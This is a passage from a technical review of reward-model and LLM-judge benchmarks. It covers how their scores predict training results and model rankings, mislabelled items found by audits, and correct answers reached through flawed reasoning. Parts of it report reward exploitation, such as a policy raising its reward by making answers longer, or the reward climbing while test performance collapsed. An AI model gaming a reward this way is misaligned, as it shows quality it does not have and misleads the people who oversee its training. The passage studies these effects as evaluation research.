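Correlations in the same data can mislead because they change with the choice of reward models. RewardBench 2 scores correlate with PPO results at about 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but at about −0.72 when the three deliberately bad ones are excluded. The positive correlation depends heavily on one terrible reward model, and the negative correlation on the Llama-based ones.

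Malik and colleagues also published these reward models' scores on other benchmarks, including both halves of PPE. These scores make it possible to compare how well preference labels and correctness labels predict mostly checkable outcomes, which Frick and colleagues' experiment did not allow. The correlations below cover the 14 reward models that were not deliberately made bad.

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-N results | Correlation with PPO results |
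|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

In Frick and colleagues' experiment, human votes predicted selection about as well as checked answers did, although six of the seven selection tests have checkable answers. The preference half therefore probably didn't succeed just because votes predict other votes. However, the 14 reward models are closely related. They share two sources of training data and differ mainly in general quality, which any decent benchmark should detect. With so few models, the gap between 0.88 and 0.85 isn't meaningful. The negative correlations with PPO results mostly reflect the lineage problem and don't show that accuracy does harm.

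For one of the deliberately bad reward models, PPE's correctness labels predicted the poor training result better than its human votes did. The reward model matched 62.2% of the human votes, the same as the average of the 14 others, but scored only 54.5% on the correctness half, lower than any of them. Training with it gave a score of 56.4, about three points below the worst result in the first group. This is only one case, and the reward model was faulty by design.

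### Judges with equal scores and unequal results

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it, and noted that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different models. In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues compared two judges that write a rationale before each verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. The researchers used each judge to train Qwen3-8B in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the model's average on eight tests improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

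Lai and colleagues found that, across the judges they tried, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38. When they gave credit for a verdict only if its rationale also matched a reference rationale, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96.

Those correlations are weaker evidence about correctness than they appear to be, because the outcome averaged five tests with checkable answers and three conversational tests that language models mark. Training with each of the six judges that have full published results lowered the average on the checkable tests, from 57.8 to between 53.7 and 57.2, and raised the conversational average from 47.4 to between 59.6 and 69.5. Among these six, the rationale-based score on HelpSteer3 correlates at only about 0.3 with the checkable average. The rationale-based measure may be a good guide to which judge improves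 chat, but there is little sign that it predicts which one preserves mathematical ability.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality graded by a language model. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also improved accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3%, but the choice of reward model made less than 1% difference on code.

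*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for a correctness benchmark. Its judges receive a full solution and a reference answer, and should approve the solution only if both the final answer and the derivation are right. The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models with rewards from five such judges, then tested the trained models on seven sets of mathematics, science and knowledge questions, all with answer keys. Judges that scored higher on the benchmark produced better models, with R² of 0.937 for the smaller base model and 0.920 for the larger one. (R², the square of Pearson's correlation, is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.) The judges' accuracy at checking final answers alone gives a lower R², about 0.55 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger.

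Five points will often lie close to a straight line by chance or for some unrelated reason, and the two best judges here come from the same family. The second base model makes the result more credible but doesn't add any judges. *PRIME* also tests a different task from JudgeBench, since its judges are given the reference answer.

Benchmarks have so far been poor at predicting results when preferences differ between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations for its benchmark of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.14 or less for two older benchmarks. The published values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, in which case a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

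### Rankings of models

A judge that ranks models on a leaderboard doesn't train anything, so nothing learns to exploit its mistakes, and random errors average out over many questions. Consistent biases do not. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the scores of eight leading models on four leaderboards. Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 was the judge, correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes. LiveBench and HELM, which mark answers against a key, correlated at 0.94 with each other. Between the two kinds, the correlations were lower:

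| | Arena-Hard (model judge) | Chatbot Arena (human votes) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| HELM | 0.40 | 0.68 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. The results for these eight models support a weaker claim, since all four correlations are positive and each is very uncertain. The judge's ranking was further from the answer-key rankings than the human ranking was, which is a reason to suspect the judge added biases of its own.

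An experiment on how errors and tone affect the judge's scores supports the same conclusion. The researchers took one model's answers and changed an important fact in each, which lowered the model's Arena-Hard score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with the facts intact, lowered it by 96%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the sarcasm runs through the whole answer while the error is in one place. The judge for this part, GPT-4o-mini, is also long out of date. Still, putting a wrong fact in every answer lowered the score so little that the leaderboard can't be a good guide to accuracy.

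Newer judges still rank models differently from one another. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges from three companies re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, each in both orders. They preregistered their analysis and hypotheses, one of which was that judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the models much as people did.

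They measured the similarity of rankings with Kendall's τ. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if a judge and the human voters order D of those pairs differently, τ = 1 − 2D/36. The human votes showed a statistically significant difference for 23 pairs. For these pairs, the last column of the table gives the number of significant differences the judge found and how many of those favoured the same model as the human votes.

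| Judge | Agreement with single votes (κ) | τ | Pairs ordered differently | Right conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

The hypothesis failed because it required a median τ above 0.8 and the median was 0.67. Rankings were stable for two judges and nearly unrelated for one. Among these five judges, better agreement with single votes went with a better ranking, unlike in Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, where a crude string search ranked the models almost perfectly.

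More verdicts would not fix the poor rankings. With 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite and Haiku reliably picked the model that humans preferred on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of them to show the preference reliably. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus did not reliably pick the preferred model on eight pairs, and Luna did not on 16. The judges favored some models more than human voters did. For example, human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth.

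Checking one judge against another company's judge helped only when one of them was bad. Flash-Lite and Haiku each reached one wrong conclusion, but it was the same one, so comparing them didn't reveal it. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors, but the two agreed on a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs.

Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model. They also dropped a sixth judge after seeing the Anthropic judges' results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. With nine models, τ is a coarse measure, and it falls from 0.89 to 0.67 when four more pairs of models are ranked in a different order. Each judge's ranking alone is compatible with purely random disagreement, so the evidence for bias comes from the judges' consistent preferences for some companies' models.

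The human ranking in this study is based on preference. Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5 and would probably do better as a judge on a benchmark of hard problems, yet Haiku's ranking was closer to the voters'. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but they had no checked answers to test this. If that explains the difference, Opus's ranking could be the better one for someone who cares about accuracy, and a correctness benchmark would be the right way to choose the judge. Testing this would require having the same five judges rank models whose accuracy is already known from an answer key.

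## Wrong, faulty and ambiguous labels in correctness benchmarks

An answer key can show which of two judges is better only if the key is right. Wrong keys penalize strong judges most, because strong judges are the most likely to work out the true answer and reject the labelled one. The other kind of label error is marking one response as the winner when neither can be defended as better.

To find both kinds of label error, Land and Bikel looked for items on which better models agree with the label less often than worse models do. They collected verdicts on 20,986 items, using 114 models from 2023 to 2026, six of them reward models. The items came from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

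### Labels that stronger models reject

The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions from the same set of answers. Land and Bikel used a version with four parameters for each item:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model's verdict matches the label, θ is the model's ability, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter b is the item's difficulty, and the parameter a is how steeply P changes with ability. P approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. On a sound response pair, d should be near 100% and c near 50%, because a weak judge guesses.

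They first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items that better models tended to get right more often. Keeping those abilities fixed, they fitted a curve to each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. The first curve can only rise with ability or stay level, and the second can only fall or stay level. They then compared the two fits:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log probability that a curve assigns to the models' actual verdicts, so a better fit has a higher ℓ. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better and the test flags the item.

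Suppose five of ten weak models agree with a pair's label, but only one of ten strong models does. The best-fitting curve that never falls is flat at 6/20, or 30%, which gives ℓ = 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.61. A falling curve can pass through 50% for the weak models and 10% for the strong ones, which gives ℓ = ½ ln 0.5 + ½(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) = −0.51. Δℓ is about 0.10, so the test flags the pair.

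One JudgeBench pair has a Δℓ of 0.25. In the question, a hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 metres, and the prey falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45. The task is to find how far it travels before it hits the ground. It lands at x = 90, and the length of the curve up to that point is

∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + 4x²/2025) dx = 209.1 metres

In one JudgeBench question, a response of 198.7 is labeled right and a response of 202.7 is labeled wrong because the answer key gives 198.7. Both responses set up the correct integral but evaluated it incorrectly, so the answer key is wrong too. Stronger models chose 202.7 more often, and it is closer to the correct value.

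### How far to trust a flag

The test flagged 874 items, or 5% of the 19,164 that remained after Land and Bikel removed items on which every generative model gave the same answer or no valid answer came out ahead. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each label and classify the label as correct, wrong or subjective. Excluding subjective items, it classified 95% of the 200 highest-ranked labels as wrong. It classified 81% of all 874 flagged labels as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

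A rate of 3% across more than 18,000 unflagged items means that the test missed about 550 unsound labels. It caught about 710, so by GPT-5.4's count it finds little more than half of the unsound labels.

The 95% also measures how far strong models agree with one another. GPT-5.4 was one of the 114 models, although leaving it out of the fit hardly changed the ranking. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the label, reached 91.5% on its own top 200. Most of the evidence in a flag is therefore that strong models reject the label, and those models may share the same error.

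The method flagged six of 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, even though two experts had to answer each question correctly before it entered the test. On one flagged question, about which of four molecules has a particular symmetry, the leading wrong choice was triisopropyl borate. Land and Bikel treat the experts' answers as correct and suggest that weak models guess on such questions while stronger ones pick the same plausible wrong option. From the verdicts alone, one cannot tell that pattern from a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel call the flagged items a queue for review, and they reviewed by hand every flagged item with a Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA.

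The share of flagged labels varies widely with the way the builders set them.

| Benchmark and set | What decides the label | Items fitted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, Knowledge | MMLU-Pro's answer key | 97 | 14 (14%) |
| JudgeBench, Reasoning | LiveBench's answer key | 66 | 3 (5%) |
| JudgeBench, Math | LiveBench's answer key | 41 | 3 (7%) |
| JudgeBench, Coding | Unit tests | 37 | 1 (3%) |
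| RewardBench, Reasoning | Unit tests and marked solutions | 1,120 | 4 (under 1%) |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | A program that checks the constraint | 112 | 23 (21%) |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | Agreement between two language models | 380 | 37 (10%) |
| RewardBench 2, Math | Majority vote, then a manual check | 147 | 13 (9%) |
| RM-Bench, Math, hard pairs | MATH's answer key | 1,385 | 35 (3%) |
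| RM-Bench, Chat, normal pairs | A planted error | 326 | 44 (13%) |
| RM-Bench, Chat, hard pairs | A planted error | 349 | 112 (32%) |

The JudgeBench figures are imprecise. The 14% for Knowledge is based on 97 pairs, so its margin of error is about seven points either way. Land and Bikel also started with only 249 JudgeBench items, although GPT-4o's answers alone supply 350 pairs, and they don't explain the difference. They left out part of RewardBench 2 as well, using 1,385 of the 1,763 prompts in the five sets they tested. The omitted JudgeBench pairs could have better or worse labels than the rest.

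### Where the errors come from

The hawk question's wrong key predates JudgeBench. Land and Bikel traced the question to a set of calculus problems that gives the correct answer, 209.1. MMLU-Pro turned it into a question with ten options and marked the wrong one as correct. Tan and colleagues then included the question and its key in JudgeBench. All six JudgeBench Knowledge items with a Δℓ above 0.05 come from MMLU-Pro. Errors from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, have spread in the same way. In one problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in total in 30 days. The key is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

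A faulty answer checker can produce a wrong label even when the answer key is right. In one JudgeBench mathematics pair, both responses correctly find that the answer is 14, option E. The prompt also asked for the letter to be written five times in a row. One response left the letter out and the other wrote it eight times, and JudgeBench labels the first as the winner. Tan and colleagues added a second check to exclude pairs that differ only in format, but this pair passed that check.

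Unit tests can also produce faulty labels. An RM-Bench prompt asks for a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The program labelled as correct ends with "return (evenCount, oddCount)", which in JavaScript returns only the second count, while the program labelled as wrong returns both. In the one flagged JudgeBench coding pair, the losing program relies on a library that the testing environment did not have. The winning program runs there but would probably be too slow for the time limit on the site the problem came from.

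Other errors come from the rule used to create a benchmark's pairs. For RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, GPT-4o condensed the correct answer, while the wrong answer kept its length and its planted error. Sometimes the condensed answer no longer fulfils the request. For a prompt requesting a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common, the answer labelled as better is a single sentence restating the task, while the answer labelled as worse contains working code. Even under Tan and colleagues' strict ordering, the single sentence should lose at the first step, because it does not follow the instruction.

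On RM-Bench's chat prompts, GPT-6 Astra was about nine points less accurate on hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, than on pairs with matching styles. The flagged share is 19 points higher on the hard pairs, so bad labels could account for the whole drop. However, a bias shared by all strong models would produce the same flags, and hard pairs are designed to detect that kind of bias. Only a person reading the pairs can tell the two explanations apart. The clearest cases are 13 chat prompts, all with hard pairs, on which every generative model rejected the label. For several of them, the answer labeled correct was a one-sentence summary of a recipe or script, and the answer labeled wrong was the recipe or script itself.

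LLMBar's rule causes a similar problem in the pairs that RewardBench took from it. In one pair, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The answer labelled as worse was written for a related question about prints that warp. Warping and detachment have many of the same causes and remedies, so that answer contains plenty of usable advice, such as applying glue stick and levelling the bed. The answer labelled as better tells the user to choose a compatible material and optimise the temperature.

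The 21% for Precise Instruction Following is surprising, because a program that checks a constraint seems like the most reliable source of labels in RewardBench 2. In one item, the user asks for at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. The answer labelled as correct contains seven, another contains eight, and none of the four contains ten. Land and Bikel suggest that the checker may have counted invalid words. But language models also miscount, and GPT-5.4 misjudged this item, apparently because it relied on other models' wrong counts. Some flags in this set probably come from judges miscounting, so 21% likely overstates the share of bad labels.

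The last group of pairs has no defensible winner. One JudgeBench question asks for the most common way in which a virus kills a cell. The keyed answer is that the virus makes the cell destroy itself, a process called apoptosis. The original question had four options. MMLU-Pro's builders added six more, including one in which the virus multiplies until the cell bursts, which textbooks cite about as often. Another question asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10. The response labeled as better uses complex numbers, while the other follows the usual convention and calls the mean undefined. In a few other pairs, both responses reach the right answer through confused reasoning.

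Tan and colleagues' selection method makes such questions more common in JudgeBench than in its sources, because it keeps only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. Suppose that 3% of MMLU-Pro questions have two defensible options and GPT-4o picks the one marked correct half the time. Five attempts would include both a "right" and a "wrong" response for 94% of those questions, compared with 25% of questions overall. The ambiguous questions would make up about 11% of those kept. A benchmark built from a stronger model's inconsistent answers would have the same problem, and it could be worse, because a strong model answers most of the sound questions consistently.

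### A blind recheck of JudgeBench

Li and colleagues used the verdicts of two judges, JEV and GPT-6, to choose which benchmark labels to check by hand. They started with all 350 JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o, 400 RewardBench pairs and 240 items from HaluEval, which tests whether an answer is supported by given evidence. A member of the team reviewed all 163 items on which at least one judge disagreed with the label, plus 20 on which both agreed with it. The reviewer saw neither the labels nor the verdicts, and could answer that both responses were acceptable, that neither was, or that the question could not be settled.

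The JudgeBench results were:

| Which judge matched the label | Pairs | Reviewer agreed with the label | Reviewer chose the other response | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only GPT-6 | 60 | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Only JEV | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Neither | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 disputed pairs and with JEV on one. In the first row, where GPT-6 matched the label and JEV did not, the reviewer never found the label wrong and found it undecidable only four times, which is good evidence that the labels are correct.

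The other two rows contain GPT-6's 24 misses. The reviewer confirmed the label in only five of them, chose the response GPT-6 had picked in two and found no clear winner in 17, so at most five are confirmed errors. GPT-6 scores 93.1% on JudgeBench, and confirmed errors account for only 1.4 of the 6.9 points it lost.

If the reviewer was right every time, a perfect judge would score about 96% on average. It would match the label on 325 pairs, miss the two with wrong labels, and have to guess on the 23 without a clear winner (the 21 in the table and two on which both judges had matched the label). A judge could also move from 93% to 96% just by matching more of the labels on those 23 pairs, so above about 93%, a higher JudgeBench score is weak evidence of a better judge. The labels are still good enough to separate GPT-6 from JEV. Using the reviewer's verdicts instead of the labels widens GPT-6's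 lead from 14.6 points to 16.0.

The review was better at finding pairs where a judge was wrongly marked incorrect than pairs where it was wrongly marked correct, because the reviewer saw only seven of the 266 pairs on which both judges matched the label. The reviewer agreed with the label on five of the seven and found no clear winner in the other two. There may be many more pairs without a clear winner among the 266, but seven is far too few for an estimate.

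The review found 25 unsound labels in 350 pairs (7%), and Land and Bikel flagged 21 of the 241 JudgeBench items they fitted (9%). The similar rates are reassuring, but both methods find bad labels mainly where strong models reject them, so both would miss most of the wrong labels that strong models accept.

Li and colleagues had planned a second human review but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead, and one author decided the 39 items on which the model and the first reviewer disagreed. The two agreed on 83.5% of the JudgeBench items but only 58% of the RewardBench items (κ = 0.29), so the RewardBench verdicts deserve much less confidence. All the human reviewers belonged to the research team, and a language model may make the same mistakes as the judges under review.

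Bad labels hid a difference between the judges on HaluEval. Both judges rejected the label on 26 of the 240 answers, and the reviewers found that the evidence contradicted the label on 24 of those. Correcting the labels raised JEV's score from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%. A buyer who relied on the original labels would have concluded that JEV, the cheaper judge, was at least as good as GPT-6.

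### Errors in preference labels

Preference labels contain errors too, and these are harder to prove. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair of responses, they found the 15 most similar prompts and showed them to a language model one at a time as examples, each with its recorded preference. They measured how much each example changed the probability that the model gave to the original pair's label. An unusually large average change in either direction suggests that the label conflicts with those of similar pairs.

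In the test set, they flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and confirmed 191 errors. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the comparisons, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in their threshold for marking a label wrong.

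Gemini found errors in 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. The rate for random pairs better represents the whole dataset, and it is fairly close to the 13 wrong labels in 100 that an earlier study found in Anthropic's data. Both rates are higher than the 7% to 9% for JudgeBench. The comparison is rough because the procedures differ and a stricter arbitrator would have found fewer errors in HH-RLHF.

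Three models trained to follow human preferences also disagreed with most of the labels that the arbitrators rejected. They disagreed with about 37% of all the test labels, but with 73% to 83% of the errors that Gemini confirmed and 87% to 95% of those that all three arbitrators confirmed. Song and colleagues point out that this agreement with the arbitrators may partly reflect preferences that language models share. No calculation can show that a rater was wrong to prefer one reply to another, the way working out an integral can show that the answer key to the hawk question is wrong. Some preferences are still hard to defend, such as a vote for harmful instructions over a safe refusal.

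Correcting the errors that Song and colleagues found made little difference to the scores. One model trained on the original data matched 68.5% of the original test labels, and 69.2% after they reversed or removed the 191 confirmed errors. Most of its disagreement with the human votes must have other causes, including errors the audit missed and differences of taste.

### A reward model that agrees with bad labels

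A judge that often agrees with wrong labels may have learned the benchmark's labels, because a judge that works out the answer for itself should reject the wrong ones. The Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel detected as wrong in the four judge benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. The other reward models behaved much like ordinary language models on these items, so such high agreement is not typical of reward models.

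Contamination is plausible because Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which may have included some of the benchmarks' items or their sources. The developers may also have tuned the model too closely to these benchmarks, or it may have learned the same tendencies that produced the bad labels. Land and Bikel could not test for overlap because the developers have not released the training data. They describe the result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

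Doubtful labels could have a large effect on a leaderboard. The audit flagged about 10% of the RewardBench 2 items it fitted. If Skywork agrees with 78% of those labels and another model agrees with 38%, Skywork gains about four points over that model. Skywork's average on RewardBench 2 is 4.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so agreement with doubtful labels could account for most of its lead.

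Wrong labels cause a similar problem for high scores on easy benchmarks. In RewardBench's chat section, the audit flagged 26 of 280 pairs. A reward model that rejected all 26 labels and got every other pair right would score about 91%. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models, and all of them scored roughly 90% to 95% on this section. If most of the flagged labels are wrong, the highest of those scores come partly from agreeing with wrong labels.

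Land and Bikel also used their curves to find where reward models are relatively strong. They kept the items' parameters fixed, estimated each model's ability on each set, and compared it with that model's average. The six reward models did better than their averages on the judge benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench, and worse on the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where the standard deviation across models is 1.

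They interpret this as specialisation in style and preference over factual knowledge. But their "preference" group includes JudgeBench and the mathematics and code pairs of RM-Bench, whose labels depend on correctness, so the two groups do not separate preference labels from correctness labels. The format of the tests could also explain the result. The reward models had to score each multiple-choice option as if it were a chatbot's whole reply, which is unlike most of their training data, while the generative models could reason before choosing.

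## Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning

An answer checker checks only the final answer, so even with a correct answer key, it can pass a response whose reasoning is flawed. If a benchmark labels such a response the winner of a pair, a judge that evaluates the reasoning has good reason to reject it, but is marked wrong for doing so.

### Pairs with badly reasoned winners

One JudgeBench question describes a solid square ABCD and a solid equilateral triangle EFG lying flat, with F touching A and G touching B. It asks how many pieces result from two straight cuts, one through E and C and the other through E and D. Both cuts cross the shared side AB, so they divide each shape into three pieces, for a total of six.

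Both responses give the answer six. The labelled winner claims that the first cut affects only the triangle, but the cut also crosses the square, and the counting that follows is confused. The loser's counting is no clearer. Land and Bikel flagged the pair in their audit because stronger models' judgments tended to contradict its label, and they concluded that neither response is clearly better.

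In a similar pair, two triangles share a side, and one cut splits each of them in two. Both responses give the correct total of four. The losing response explains it cleanly, while the winning one first states that the cut splits neither triangle and then that it splits both. Tan and colleagues' rule puts logical correctness above style, so the loser should have won. It is also unclear why JudgeBench includes the pair, since one response in every pair should have a wrong final answer. Land and Bikel suggest that GPT-4o-mini misread the last line of the winning response and marked it wrong, but that mistake should have made it the loser.

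RM-Bench has four pairs with a similar fault. The task is to write 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5) as a single fraction. The labelled winner miscopies the expression as 1 + 2/3 + 4/5, which equals 37/15, but then works from the correct expression and reaches 29/19, the right answer. The loser copies the expression correctly. Every generative model in the audit rejected the label on all four pairs.

The right verdict is harder to settle when the other response gets the answer wrong. Li and colleagues describe a JudgeBench pair about a parachutist with mass m = 80 and drag constant k = 0.27, who falls from rest. The task is to find the distance fallen by the time the parachutist reaches 95% of terminal speed. Drag grows with the square of speed, so after a fall of h metres the speed is √(1 − e^(−2kh/m)) times terminal speed, and

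h = −m ln(1 − 0.95²) / 2k = −80 × ln(0.0975) / 0.54 = 344.9 metres

The labelled winner picks the correct option, 345 metres, after a flawed derivation, and the loser ends at 270 metres. GPT-6 gave the winner a probability of 0.94, while JEV gave the loser 0.91. Both judges had the same instructions, which mentioned both the final answer and the derivation. JEV writes no rationale, so it is impossible to tell whether it chose the loser because of the winner's flawed derivation or because it failed to work out the distance.

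Li and colleagues then instructed JEV to prioritize the correctness of the final answer and reran it on all 350 pairs. When each pair was shown in only one order, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 79.4%, a gain of three pairs (95% interval −1.1 to 3.1 points). Across both orders combined, accuracy stayed at 79.6%. Unclear instructions about what to prioritize therefore explain little of the 14.6-point gap between JEV and GPT-6.

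The result does not show that winning responses with flawed reasoning are rare, though, because an instruction to prefer the correct answer does not help a judge that cannot work out that 345 is correct. Li and colleagues reran only JEV. Rerunning GPT-6 would have been more informative, because a strong judge is more likely to notice both the right answer and the bad derivation.

### How common flawed-reasoning passes are

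Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people check the reasoning in 859 mathematics solutions with correct answers. Two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions. The annotators found flawed reasoning in 304 of them (35%), but the rate varied widely across the four tests used.

| Test | Correct answers checked | Flawed reasoning | Share |
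|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

Some of these flaws are minor. Of 131 flaws the team sorted by type, the most common kind (34) was ignoring a condition that turned out not to matter, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Another 21 were "Miracle Steps", where the correct expression appears after reasoning that does not lead to it.

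Other correct answers are coincidences. In one problem, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the model must find where it started. The model reversed the process only twice, because it counted each of the three moves as a full round. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1). One round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and a second returns the point to where it started, so reversing two rounds gives the same result as reversing six.

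Mang and colleagues suspect that Miracle Steps come partly from memory. They had the model answer problems without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This fits with the model having learned the answers in training, but it is only a correlation, and the model could easily have guessed some of the right answers in 64 attempts.

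To test stronger models, the researchers selected 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 answered each problem once, and people checked the reasoning behind the correct answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Flawed reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
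| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These problems were likely to provoke flawed reasoning, so the models' usual rates are probably lower. The samples are very small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about 5% to 31%. o4-mini's rate may be overstated because its answers were so brief that annotators sometimes struggled to assess the reasoning. But some of the flaws are real gaps, as in a problem about two rectangles with four corners on one line, where every model overlooked some of the possible orders of those corners.

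Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a higher rate without choosing problems to provoke flaws. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open reasoning models, supplied solutions to 146 competition problems, and mathematics graduate students reviewed them in three rounds. The final answer was right in 117 solutions, but the reasoning was sound in only 58 of those, so half were flawed-reasoning passes. All 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had flawed reasoning, as did 24 of 52 on a Chinese contest and 22 of 52 on OpenMathReasoning, a public collection used to train models. (The paper's text gives the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning as 57.7%, but its table shows that this is the share with sound reasoning.)

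Some of these solutions were counted as flawed because the standard was strict. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow logically from the ones before, as in a proof, and guessing was the main fault in 34% of the flawed solutions. Someone who needs only a number may reasonably test a pattern on a few cases and trust it, and the resulting answer is not pure luck even though the solution fails as a proof.

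### Why JudgeBench's rate is unknown

None of these rates can be applied to JudgeBench, because most of its pairs are not mathematics. Many test knowledge, and a response to those may recall a fact and offer little reasoning to check. The knowledge questions are also multiple-choice, so a bad argument can reach the right answer far more easily than it can on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

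JudgeBench's selection method probably raises the rate as well. Suppose GPT-4o understands half of a set of questions and gets 90% of those right, then guesses on the other half and gets 10% right. Guesses then make up a tenth of its right answers. JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, which at these rates means 41% of each half. Each question it keeps supplies one winning response, so guesses make up half of the winning responses.

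The numbers are invented, but the filter does remove questions that GPT-4o reliably gets right, and its solutions to those questions are the most likely to be sound.

The existing audits do not measure how often winning responses reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Land and Bikel's method misses flawed winning responses that strong models accept. The reviewer in Li and colleagues' study chose the better response overall, and could reasonably have picked one with a bad derivation because its answer was right. To find the rate, experts would have to check the working in every winning response against a stated standard.

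### What flawed winners cost a careful judge

Suppose that a share f of the winning responses are flawed-reasoning passes. One judge works out each answer and picks the response that matches, and is right on 95% of all pairs. Another judge checks the steps, and is also right on 95% of pairs whose winner is sound. When the winner is flawed, the second judge finds errors in both responses and picks the labelled winner with probability q. Its accuracy is

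0.95(1 − f) + qf

| Flawed winners | Judge that matches answers | Judge that checks steps, q = 0.5 | Judge that checks steps, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 95.0% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

When q is 0.5, the judge cannot tell which of two bad solutions is better. A lower q means the winner's errors tend to be easier to spot, as in the response that contradicts itself about whether the cut splits the triangles. If a tenth of the winners are flawed, checking the steps lowers the judge's score by at least 4.5 points. This drop is larger than the gaps between the strongest judges on JudgeBench, so the benchmark could rank a more careful judge below a less careful one.

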